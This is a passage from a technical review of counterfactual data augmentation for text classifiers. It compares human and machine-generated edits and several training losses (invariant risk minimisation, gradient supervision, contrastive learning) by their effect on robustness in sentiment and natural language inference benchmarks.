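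For NLI, Dixit and colleagues added 9,500 edits to MultiNLI. On HANS, which tests whether a model mistakes copied words for entailment, DeBERTa scored 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's own edits and 72.6% with CORE's. About 15% of GPT-3's edits added, removed or changed a negation, compared with 7% of CORE's, and 23% were simple word replacements, compared with 12%. Both sets had equally many edits made by the same language model, and the results fit the prediction. However, Dixit and colleagues report that 40% of CORE's edits had wrong labels but give no figure for GPT-3's own, so differences in label accuracy could explain part of the gap. On the other NLI tests, CORE's edits added at most two points.

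New words from other texts are not enough to produce the gain on HANS. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their search program with an ordinary one that looks for shared words, the score fell to 60.5%, below the result with no retrieval. Such a search tends to return sentences that repeat the original's words. This may have led GPT-3 to reuse them, which would strengthen the shortcut that HANS tests for.

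### Leaving out one kind of edit at a time

Because Polyjuice lets the user choose the type of edit, a researcher can remove one type and see what a classifier fails to learn. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, did this with sentences from SST-2. They used 1,000 Polyjuice edits of eight types but had people label only 100 of them. They trained a second classifier on those 100 to label an edit by comparing it with the original sentence and that sentence's label. This classifier labelled the other 900, and they trained RoBERTa on the full set. This worked about as well as having people label all 1,000.

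The table gives RoBERTa's error rate on held-out edits of each type. In the middle column, both classifiers trained without the type in question.

| Edit type in the test | No edits in training | Other seven types | All eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Change of number or quantity | 18.1% | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| Word replacement | 21.4% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Phrase replacement | 20.7% | 13.3% | 1.4% |
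| Insertion | 17.5% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Deletion | 21.0% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Restructured sentence | 18.3% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Shuffled phrases | 17.4% | 9.0% | 2.1% |

Training on the other types of edit always helped. It gave about 80% of the full benefit for insertions and deletions, probably because an insertion is a deletion in reverse, but only 31% for changes of number or quantity. Even when trained on seven other kinds of edit, RoBERTa made about seven times as many errors on changed quantities as it did when its training included some of them. This is closer to the failure in the pizza example than anything in Joshi and He's results, where training on word replacements had no consistent effect on number changes.

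Of all the attempts to widen the edits, this comparison comes closest to changing only their variety, because the generator, the originals and the labelling method stayed the same. Balashankar and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the lost edits when they removed a type, but losing roughly an eighth of the edits is unlikely to explain errors rising by a factor of 2.5 to 9.5. The labelling classifier had less information about a type it had never seen, but this had little effect. When they withheld a type from that classifier alone, RoBERTa's error rate stayed below 2.6% for every type.

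But the test edits came from the same generator as the training edits, so the result doesn't show that a wider set helps with ordinary text. To check this, Balashankar and colleagues tested on reviews and tweets from other sources. With all eight types, the error rate fell from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon reviews, from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp and from 15.2% to 11.9% on tweets. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training text, since they give no result for adding 1,000 unedited sentences.

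Part of the improvement depends on which edits Balashankar and colleagues used. Their generator repeatedly produced new edits similar to those whose labels the classifier was least sure of. Without this step, the same number of edits, labelled in a similar way, gave error rates of 17.2% on Amazon, 13.1% on Yelp and 13.6% on tweets. They attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the selected edits, but they didn't measure diversity, and edits that leave a classifier unsure may help simply because they are harder.

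### Dropping the demand for minimal change

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) suspected in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal change was the problem, because small substitutions produce stilted sentences that repeat the same few patterns. Their system keeps the topic of a review sentence and rewrites the rest. It first picks out the words that name things, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative sentences then writes a new sentence that must contain those words. One variant starts from the first word of the original, and the other keeps the longest opening that a sentiment classifier labels neutral.

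In one original, the writer had to rent a Dreamcast, a games console, to play a game and can't wait to buy it for another console. The variant with the neutral opening keeps the first part but ends with the writer unable to recommend the game. In the looser variant, the writer says only that the game is not nearly as good as the Dreamcast version.

Howard and colleagues compared these edits with human edits and with minimal edits from two earlier programs. Every training set had 8,173 sentences from film reviews, and all but the first included 2,203 edits. The table shows averages over 30 runs of RoBERTa.

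| Source of edits | SST-2 | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Program that swaps in antonyms | 89.2% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Program that removes or replaces key words | 89.7% | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Loose edits from the first word | 92.1% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Loose edits from the neutral opening | 92.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
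| Human minimal edits | 91.0% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The loose edits beat both programs on every test set but had little or no advantage over minimal edits by people. Human edits did better on tweets, loose edits did slightly better on Yelp, and the two tied on Amazon. Loose edits beat human ones most clearly on SST-2, but the versions of GPT-2 that wrote the loose edits had trained on all of SST-2, including the test sentences. Howard and colleagues think it unlikely that this exposed the classifier to SST-2 text, but the edits could still resemble that text in style.

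The gain over the two programs is also poor evidence that variety helps. Howard and colleagues measured diversity as the number of different two-word sequences relative to the amount of text. It was 0.38 and 0.45 for the loose edits, 0.49 for the human edits, and 0.56 and 0.58 for the two programs. By that measure, the less diverse machine edits trained the better classifiers. The measure is imperfect because the ratio tends to fall as a set grows, and the programs produced fewer edits. The loose edits were more fluent, in that they were far more predictable to a large language model than the programs' edits, some of which were hardly grammatical. They also flipped the sentiment more often, although only about half of a sample of the edits with a neutral opening did so.

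Moving further from the original brought no additional benefit. Howard and colleagues produced several loose edits of each sentence and kept either the one most similar to the original or the one least similar. The more similar edits did slightly better on tweets and Amazon reviews and about the same on Yelp. When they dropped the requirement to keep the original's subject matter, accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. New text with the opposite sentiment is therefore less useful than even a loose edit. Raising the number of loose edits from 4,732 to 7,489 kept improving accuracy on expert-edited film reviews but made no difference on Amazon.

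### More edits as well as wider ones

A language model can produce far more edits than anyone would pay people to write, so it is hard to tell whether a benefit comes from quantity or variety. In *DISCO*, Chen and colleagues split each SNLI premise into phrases, replaced one phrase at a time with a blank, and asked GPT-3 to fill the blank so that a different label applied. Trying every phrase directly counters the habit of changing only the most obvious one. A program then discarded edits that relied on common negation words or copied too much of the other sentence. Finally, a larger NLI model was used to keep only the edits that raised its confidence in the new label.

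Chen and colleagues checked 510 of DISCO's edits and found that 83.1% had the intended label, compared with 82.6% of human edits, so wrong labels can't explain a difference between the two. Self-BLEU was 0.23 for DISCO and 0.79 for human edits. By a second measure, which compares whole sets of examples instead of matching words, DISCO's edits were also further from the originals than human edits were.

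They then trained a large version of RoBERTa on different mixtures. The "hard" pairs in the table are a difficult subset of MultiNLI, and QNLI consists of question-passage pairs.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Hard MultiNLI, matched | Hard MultiNLI, mismatched | QNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 64.5% | 73.1% |
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 78.0% | 79.1% | 73.4% | 65.8% |
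| The same part and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| The same part and DISCO edits | 165,418 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Using five times as many SNLI pairs barely changed the scores on hard MultiNLI pairs and lowered the score on QNLI, so quantity alone does not explain the gain over unedited text. The gain over human edits is more doubtful, since the DISCO mixture contains about eight times as many added pairs. The original pairs also differ, because Chen and colleagues edited SNLI pairs that are ambiguous for models. The filtering model was also larger and more accurate than the classifier, so training on the pairs it selected transfers some of its NLI ability to the classifier.

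Another of their tests, which bears more directly on coverage, counted a pair of texts as correct only if the model labelled both the original and its revision correctly. On the human edits, the model trained on part of SNLI scored 59.1%. Adding human edits to its training data raised this to 63.6%, and adding DISCO's edits instead raised it to 64.1%. On new edits by GPT-3, adding human edits raised the score from 51.1% to 54.1%, while adding DISCO's raised it to 60.3%. Training on DISCO's edits thus helped about as much as training on human edits when the model was tested on human edits, and much more when it was tested on GPT-3's. Wider coverage would explain this pattern, but a larger number of edits could too.

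*AutoCAD* provides some evidence that quantity matters. It uses a program to find the words that matter most to a classifier and the language model T5 to replace them. In tests with 20,000 SNLI pairs, raising the number of edits per pair from one to ten increased BERT's average accuracy on other NLI test sets from 68.4% to 70.9%. With one edit per pair, AutoCAD also beat the human edits, but it had up to three times as many edits, and the lead depended on the classifier:

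| Classifier | Without edits | Human edits | AutoCAD edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, small version | 60.4% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| BERT, large version | 67.4% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, small version | 72.1% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa, large version | 75.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

The extra machine edits raised the accuracy of the large version of RoBERTa by 0.2 points. If the variety or quantity of edits supplies causal features that human edits miss, a classifier with better pretraining may already have learned most of them. The human edits raised this model's accuracy by three points, so it still had room to improve.

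A change to T5's training illustrates how hard it is to separate variety from label accuracy. *AutoCAD* penalises T5 for writing the original words when it should be writing for a different label. This increased both the number of distinct word sequences in the edits and the share of edits that flipped the label, which rose from 42% to 69%.

### When people make better edits

Human edits did better in other comparisons. The 2020 paper by Kaushik and colleagues compared them with style transfer, an older family of programs that rewrite a text in a different tone or with the opposite sentiment. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training with human edits and between 61.8% and 78.4% after training with the programs' rewrites. Human edits had a 3.3-point lead over unedited reviews, which would put the unedited baseline at about 80%, above all the scores from the programs' rewrites. The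 rewrites may have been narrow, but garbled text or text with the wrong sentiment would also lower accuracy.

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen et al., 2023) examines the edits as well as the scores, which gives more insight into the reasons. It compares human edits of sexist and hateful messages with edits by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (an open language model from Google) and Polyjuice. All training sets were the same size. Edits made up half of each augmented set for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, and the sexism edits again went only from sexist to non-sexist.

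On hate speech messages from other sources, RoBERTa did best after training with human edits. Among the models trained with only one kind of edit, those using ChatGPT's edits came second in both tasks, with results closer to those from human edits for sexism than for hate speech. Training with edits from Flan-T5 or Polyjuice gave poor results.

Sen and colleagues had assumed that every machine edit flipped the label, as a fully automatic system would have to assume. They then labelled 100 edits from each program for each task by hand. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate-speech edits. Across all three programs the failure rates were 57% and 70%, which implies that Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together failed about 79% of the time for sexism and 84% for hate speech. Flan-T5, for example, changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks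 into one that men are less willing, which is just as sexist.

These failures match the ranking closely. ChatGPT came nearest to people in the task where its labels were most accurate, and the two programs that seldom flipped the label did worst. The human edits had an unfair advantage because people had checked them and removed the invalid ones. So the result shows that correct labels matter a great deal when edits are half of the training data, but not that people's edits were more varied. CORE also made errors, but its edits were only 6% of the training data.

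Changing more of the text was not enough either. ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 tokens per hate-speech message, while people changed 6.7. Sen and colleagues suggest that, besides having wrong labels, ChatGPT's hate-speech edits were too easy. A classifier could learn their labels more easily than those of human edits, perhaps because ChatGPT removed everything that made the message hard to classify.

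For sexism, the best training set was a mixture of edits by people and by all three programs. It beat the human edits alone even though about 44% of its edits had the wrong label, assuming it drew on each source in proportion to the number of edits available. The variety of the edits may explain this, but so may the wrong labels. A failed machine edit often still mentions women but is labelled "non-sexist", which would accidentally weaken the link between gender words and sexism that the human edits strengthen. Testing a mixture of correctly labelled edits would help to decide between these explanations.

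*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that, for hate speech, edits by large language models can train better detectors than human edits, the opposite of what Sen and colleagues concluded. It argues that minimal human edits often leave offensive content in a message that is supposed to be harmless. If so, human edits have labelling errors too, and which kind of edit trains the better detector may depend on how strictly each team checked its labels.

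### The habits of language models

Language models evidently tend towards certain edits too, such as negation for GPT-3 and deleting gender words for ChatGPT. They may have learned some of these tendencies from human-written text. In a crowd, some workers change what others leave alone, but one model with one prompt may skip the same things thousands of times.

Blocking a favourite edit can lower accuracy. DISCO's filter discarded edits that relied on negation, and 78.5% of its edits from entailment to contradiction had the intended label, compared with 86.4% of the human ones. Chen and colleagues think that negation is a simple way to produce a contradiction reliably, and that GPT-3's more inventive edits often produced a neutral statement instead. However, DISCO did much better than people at turning contradictions into entailments, with 92.4% correct compared with 82.3%.

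Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of the 1,244 sexist statements that Sen and colleagues gave it. It offers eight types of edit, but its option for shuffling phrases never produced an edit in either of their tasks, so training data made with it won't necessarily include all eight.

The failure rates of GPT-3 and ChatGPT date from 2022 and 2023. Wang and Song's results on HateCheck suggest that current models make far fewer mistakes when classifying such text, so they should also be better at filtering out edits that don't fit their intended label. But more accurate labels do not ensure wider coverage. Román Jaimes let GPT-5-mini change only the subject, action or setting of a premise, so even flawless edits might never teach a classifier about numbers. The prompt set those limits, and a researcher could easily add other kinds of change to it.

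The 2026 studies haven't tested the prediction directly either. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* filtered out faulty edits rather than narrow ones. Revising an edit until a classifier changes its prediction, as in *iFlip*, raises the share of edits that work. But a procedure that stops at the first successful change will leave "two" unchanged whenever changing "eating" is enough.

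## Training methods meant to recover the features that edits left alone

Wider edits cost money or depend on what a language model tends to produce. Several groups have therefore kept the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues and changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The ordinary loss measures how badly a classifier predicts each text's label. It doesn't take into account which texts are revisions or which original each one came from. The newer methods add a term that uses this information, usually to make the classifier use evidence the editors left alone.

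In the linear model of Joshi and He, the neglected causal features U and the shortcuts S both point to the correct label in the original texts and to the wrong one in the revisions. Because U and S behave identically in the training data, no loss calculated from those texts alone can favour U over S. A method has to draw on something else, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

### Two extra terms in the loss

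In the linear models, training on the originals alone gives weight to the neglected causal features but also to the shortcuts, while training with narrow edits gives weight to neither. To combine the strengths of the two, Fan and colleagues minimise

L = L_P + α·L_IRM + β·L_OCD,

where L_P is the ordinary prediction loss and α and β set the weight of the extra terms.

L_IRM comes from invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for training data from several sources, or environments. It looks for a classifier that is optimal in every environment at once, which should exclude features whose link with the label changes between them. Fan and colleagues treat the originals as one environment and the revisions as the other. Imagine multiplying the classifier's outputs by a number ω. If moving ω slightly away from 1 would lower the prediction loss R in an environment,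 the classifier is not optimal there. The term adds up the squared slopes at ω = 1:

L_IRM = (dR/dω in the originals)² + (dR/dω in the revisions)².

L_OCD (orthogonal component distance) is the squared distance between the orthogonal components of an original text's representation and its revision's. A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights for each label, and it scores a text by taking the dot product of that vector and the text's representation. Only the part of the representation that lies along the vector affects the score. The orthogonal component is the remaining part, at right angles to the vector. Fan and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the shortcuts, which should match in the two versions if the editor left them alone.

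### What the terms do in the linear model

The first term cannot restore U in Joshi and He's model. A positive text there has averages of *e*, *u* and *s* in the originals and *e*, −*u* and −*s* in the revisions. For a classifier with weights *w*, let *p* be the part of its average score for a positive text that comes from E, and *q* the part that comes from U and S together. With squared errors, the two slopes are zero when

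- in the originals, |*w*|² + (*p* + *q*)² = *p* + *q*
- in the revisions, |*w*|² + (*p* − *q*)² = *p* − *q*

Subtracting one line from the other gives *q* = 0 or *p* = ½. If the edits are partial, *p* = ½ is impossible, so U and S together must contribute nothing. The remaining classifier with the smallest error gives U and S no weight and gives E the weights *e*/(1 + *a*). Ordinary training on narrow edits already produces this classifier, so adding the term changes nothing. Invariant risk minimisation keeps features whose link with the label is stable, and narrow edits reverse that link for a neglected causal feature just as they do for a shortcut.

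Other studies have also found problems with invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version, which penalises slopes as Fan and colleagues do, can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and is extremely fragile to sampling. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) concludes that the method can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training.

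L_OCD does not help recover U either, because U is already the same in both versions of a text. It may still help against shortcuts. Pulling the two representations together makes revisions harder to recognise, and a network that recognises them could keep using words like "horror".

Real networks are nonlinear and pretrained, so the terms may help in ways this model leaves out. But better accuracy alone would not show that the classifier had recovered neglected evidence.

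### Gains of one or two points

With the human edits, the extra terms raised average out-of-domain accuracy for all three models.

| Model | Sentiment, ordinary loss | Sentiment, extra terms | NLI, ordinary loss | NLI, extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 70.6% | 74.3% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
| BERT | 88.4% | 90.1% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa | 91.6% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 72.7% |

Fan and colleagues then removed one term at a time in the sentiment task. In most cases accuracy fell markedly whichever term they removed, so both seem to contribute. They did not compare the terms with an unrelated way of reducing overfitting, such as stronger weight decay. That comparison matters because they kept the version of each model that did best on its training set, so almost any method that reduces overfitting might help.

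The gains also depend on the baseline. In their shorter paper of the same year, Fan and colleagues reported the same 90.1% accuracy for BERT on sentiment with the extra terms, but 89.0% instead of 88.4% with the ordinary loss, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 1.1. In that paper, the extra terms lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 86.9% to 84.9%.

Fan and colleagues think the edits conceal sentence structure, and their examples of that failure come from SST-2. If the terms restored that structure, the improvement should show on SST-2. RoBERTa's results fit this prediction, with a rise from 85.5% to 89.6% on SST-2 and almost no change on Amazon and Yelp. BERT's results do not, since in the longer paper it gained 2.9 points on Amazon and 1.8 on Yelp but only 0.2 on SST-2. If NLI edits miss more than sentiment edits do, the pretrained models should also have gained more on NLI than on sentiment,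 but they did not clearly do so.

The extra terms helped most with edits made by programs, raising RoBERTa's accuracy on sentiment from 81.6% to 87.5% with one set of edits and from 83.8% to 88.8% with another. This fits the diagnosis, since programs that swap words probably make narrower edits than people. But RoBERTa scored 90.3% when trained on the originals alone, so these edits lowered accuracy and the extra terms reversed only part of the drop. Any method that reduced the influence of bad edits could have done the same.

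### Following the direction of an edit

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, had used the pairs differently three years earlier. They wanted the classifier to respond to the change that the editor made. A network's gradient at a text, *g*, is the direction in which its output rises fastest as the text's numerical representation changes. Let *d* be the step from the negative version of a text to the positive one. Their extra loss is

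L_GS = 1 − (*g*·*d*) / (|*g*| |*d*|),

which is zero when the two directions coincide. They add λ times this to the ordinary loss.

If edits change all the causal features, *d* contains everything the classifier should respond to and no shortcuts. If they change only some, the loss penalises the ideal classifier. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so when *d* covers only E, the loss is zero only if U has no weight. In Joshi and He's model, the ideal classifier has a loss of 1 − √*a*, which is 0.29 when the edits cover half of the causal evidence. Gradient supervision therefore reinforces the classifier's tendency to neglect unedited features. Adding unedited text normally weakens that tendency, but it would not remove the penalty on each pair.

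In the pizza example, the pair with "eating" and "drinking" would train the classifier to ignore the number of children in that sentence, even though changing the number would also flip the label. The classifier might still learn about numbers from other pairs, because a network's gradient can differ between texts. The constraint is closer to correct for film reviews, where an edit usually reverses most of the opinions.

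Teney and colleagues tested the idea on small classifiers that average the word vectors of a text's first 32 tokens. With the human edits, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon reviews, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp. On MultiNLI, the edits had lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%.

They also ran a control that Fan and colleagues did not, matching texts at random instead of with their own revisions. For sentiment, the classifier's score on Amazon fell to only 47.4%. For NLI, random pairs gave 45.7% on MultiNLI, so three quarters of the improvement there did not depend on the edits' directions. True pairs mattered more on the edited test pairs, where the scores were 61.2% with true pairs, 58.6% with random pairs and 57.8% without the extra loss.

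The difference between the tasks probably reflects λ, the weight of the extra loss. The best λ was 20 for sentiment and 0.01 for NLI, so random directions could do far more damage in sentiment. The small λ for NLI is also consistent with NLI edits pointing in a direction that is only partly right, though the two classifiers differ too much for a direct comparison of λ.

### Comparing each text with many others

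Contrastive training moves the representations of texts with the same label together and those of texts with different labels apart. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, apply it to the human edits with the stated aim of making models use more than the edited words. They put each original in the same batch as its revisions. For a text *i* and another text *j* with the same label, the contrastive loss is

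−log [ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / ( exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ) ) ],

averaged over all such *j*. The sum runs over every text *n* in the batch with a different label, *s* is the cosine similarity of two representations, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. The total is λ times this plus 1 − λ times the ordinary loss.

Qiu and colleagues first consider a single pair, a text and its edited version. Increasing the weight on an edited word raises the score of one version and lowers that of the other, which helps the model tell them apart. Changing the weight on an unedited word moves both scores the same way, so it does little to reduce the ordinary loss. The contrastive loss also compares the text with others in the batch, which differ from it in words that the edit left unchanged as well. Qiu and colleagues calculate the gradient of this loss and show that it contains products of all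 the features.

This does not show that the model learns to give weight to the neglected evidence. The ordinary loss also covers the other texts in the batch, and the "unedited words" in the argument include both shortcuts and causal features. In a complete set of pairs, a complaint that no editor changed appears in both texts of its pair, so it separates the labels no better than "horror" does.

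In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with BERT, the best λ was 0.7 for sentiment and 0.4 for NLI. They suggest that sentiment models need more correction because sentiment edits follow fewer patterns. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' account, which holds that NLI edits leave more out.

Most usefully, they compare the three methods on the same human edits, averaging results over ten runs for sentiment and seven for NLI. The NLI scores combine MultiNLI's two test sets with three variants that add misleading negations, spelling errors or extra word overlap. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT for comparing sentences.

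| Model and task | Edits, ordinary loss | Gradient supervision | Fan and colleagues' terms | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.7% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Sentence-BERT, sentiment | 85.1% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| T5, sentiment | 88.1% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| BERT, NLI | 52.7% | 54.2% | 54.8% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa, NLI | 63.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
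| Sentence-BERT, NLI | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.6% | 53.3% |
| T5, NLI | 63.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 65.0% |

The contrastive loss helped in all eight rows. Gradient supervision helped in five, as did Fan and colleagues' terms, but BERT's gain on sentiment from those terms disappeared. The rerun may not have used the best settings for the older methods, since a team usually tunes its own method most carefully.

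### Recovered evidence or ordinary regularisation?

In the NLI comparison, Fan and colleagues' loss terms mainly reduced reliance on a shortcut that the edits had strengthened. With the ordinary loss, RoBERTa scored 45.8% on the test with misleading negations after training on the edits, compared with 52.5% after training on the same amount of unedited text. Adding the terms raised its score to 51.7%. That test accounts for all of RoBERTa's average gain from the terms and about two thirds of BERT's. On MultiNLI itself, neither model gained more than half a point.

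For sentiment, a contrastive loss helps about as much on unedited reviews as on human edits. Qiu and colleagues ran two contrastive methods on unedited reviews, and the better one raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.1% to 89.5%. On the human edits, their own method raised it from 87.7% to 89.9%. Gains of this size are therefore not evidence that the edits had made the model neglect any features.

On NLI, by contrast, the better contrastive method without edits added almost nothing for BERT and 1.3 points for RoBERTa, while the contrastive loss on the edits added about three points for each. The pairs evidently contain information that the ordinary loss does not fully use. For RoBERTa, nearly two thirds of the gain from the edits again came from the negation test, so that gain is partly protection against a shortcut. BERT's gain was spread more evenly over the five tests, so more of it could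 come from recovered evidence.

Adding data has a larger effect than improving the loss. In *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, Yang, Hwang and So (2024) used programs to write versions of the NLI originals with all three labels, by swapping nouns or generating new sentences. Adding these raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on MultiNLI from about 59% to 70%. A contrastive loss that compared each original with its new versions added another 0.8 points. When Qiu and colleagues kept their loss but raised the number of human revisions per original from one to four, T5's average on the NLI tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. They credit the diversity of the revisions, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs.

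Repeating Joshi and He's test of ordinary training with each loss would settle whether the losses recover the features that edits left alone, but nobody appears to have done this. For example, a researcher could train with each loss on insertions alone and check whether accuracy on number changes and negations recovers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No recent method seems to aim directly at causal features that editors left alone. The nearest is *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trains RoBERTa on sets of three texts: an original, a revision by GPT-4o-mini with the opposite label, and a copy of the original with some unimportant words masked. In the model's representations, the loss moves the copy towards the original and the revision away from it. *SALAD* identifies unimportant words by deleting one part of speech at a time, such as all verbs, and measuring how far a trained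 classifier's accuracy falls.

Average out-of-domain accuracy was 92.2% for sentiment and 74.5% for NLI, compared with 88.9% and 71.6% after ordinary training on human edits. When Bae and colleagues used machine revisions as ordinary training data, accuracy was only 89.6% and 68.8%, so the gain does not come from better revisions. Most of the gain does not depend on the masking either. When they kept the new loss but replaced the masked copies with randomly altered ones, accuracy was 91.5% and 73.8%. With paraphrases, it was 91.9% and 72.5%.

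The masking may even weaken a model's use of the evidence that Fan and colleagues want to recover. Bae and colleagues count conjunctions among the less significant words that a model should rely on less. Few reviews depend on a "but" for their label, so deleting every conjunction would barely change average accuracy. Yet the word is decisive in a sentence that calls a film predictable and then praises it.

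Other work avoids the problem by changing what gets edited. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, then edits them one at a time. The edits cover every listed quality but might miss one that isn't on the list. Matton and colleagues edit only the shortcut, at test time. In a task about people's occupations, for instance, Claude Opus changes or removes every sign of the person's gender. The causal text stays the same, so these edits don't lead a model to neglect any of it.

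### Limiting reliance on the edited features

Joshi and He end their paper by proposing to "regularize the model to limit the reliance on the perturbed features". They did not test this, and no direct test by anyone else has turned up.

Judging by the linear model, penalizing the weights on the edited features E would not help a classifier use the unedited features U. Suppose training on complete pairs includes a penalty of κ times the squared weights on E. The weights on E shrink from *e*/(1 + *a*) to *e*/(1 + *a* + κ), but the weights on U stay at zero because U still has no correlation with the label or with E. The classifier becomes less confident but makes the same predictions.

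The penalty has more effect if unedited texts outnumber revisions, since U then keeps some of its correlation with the label. The penalty then moves weight from E to U, but it also moves weight to the shortcuts in the same proportion. Favouring U over the shortcuts would require knowing which unedited features are causal, and with that knowledge it would be simpler to penalise the shortcuts. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) takes this simpler approach, using lists of causal and spurious words.

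*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) comes closer to the proposal. It estimates how much adding or removing a feature really changes the label, then penalises a classifier whose output changes by more or less than that. Such a penalty could lower the weight of an overused word without removing it, and raise the weight of a neglected one. However, because the edits never change a word like "two", its effect would have to be estimated from another source.
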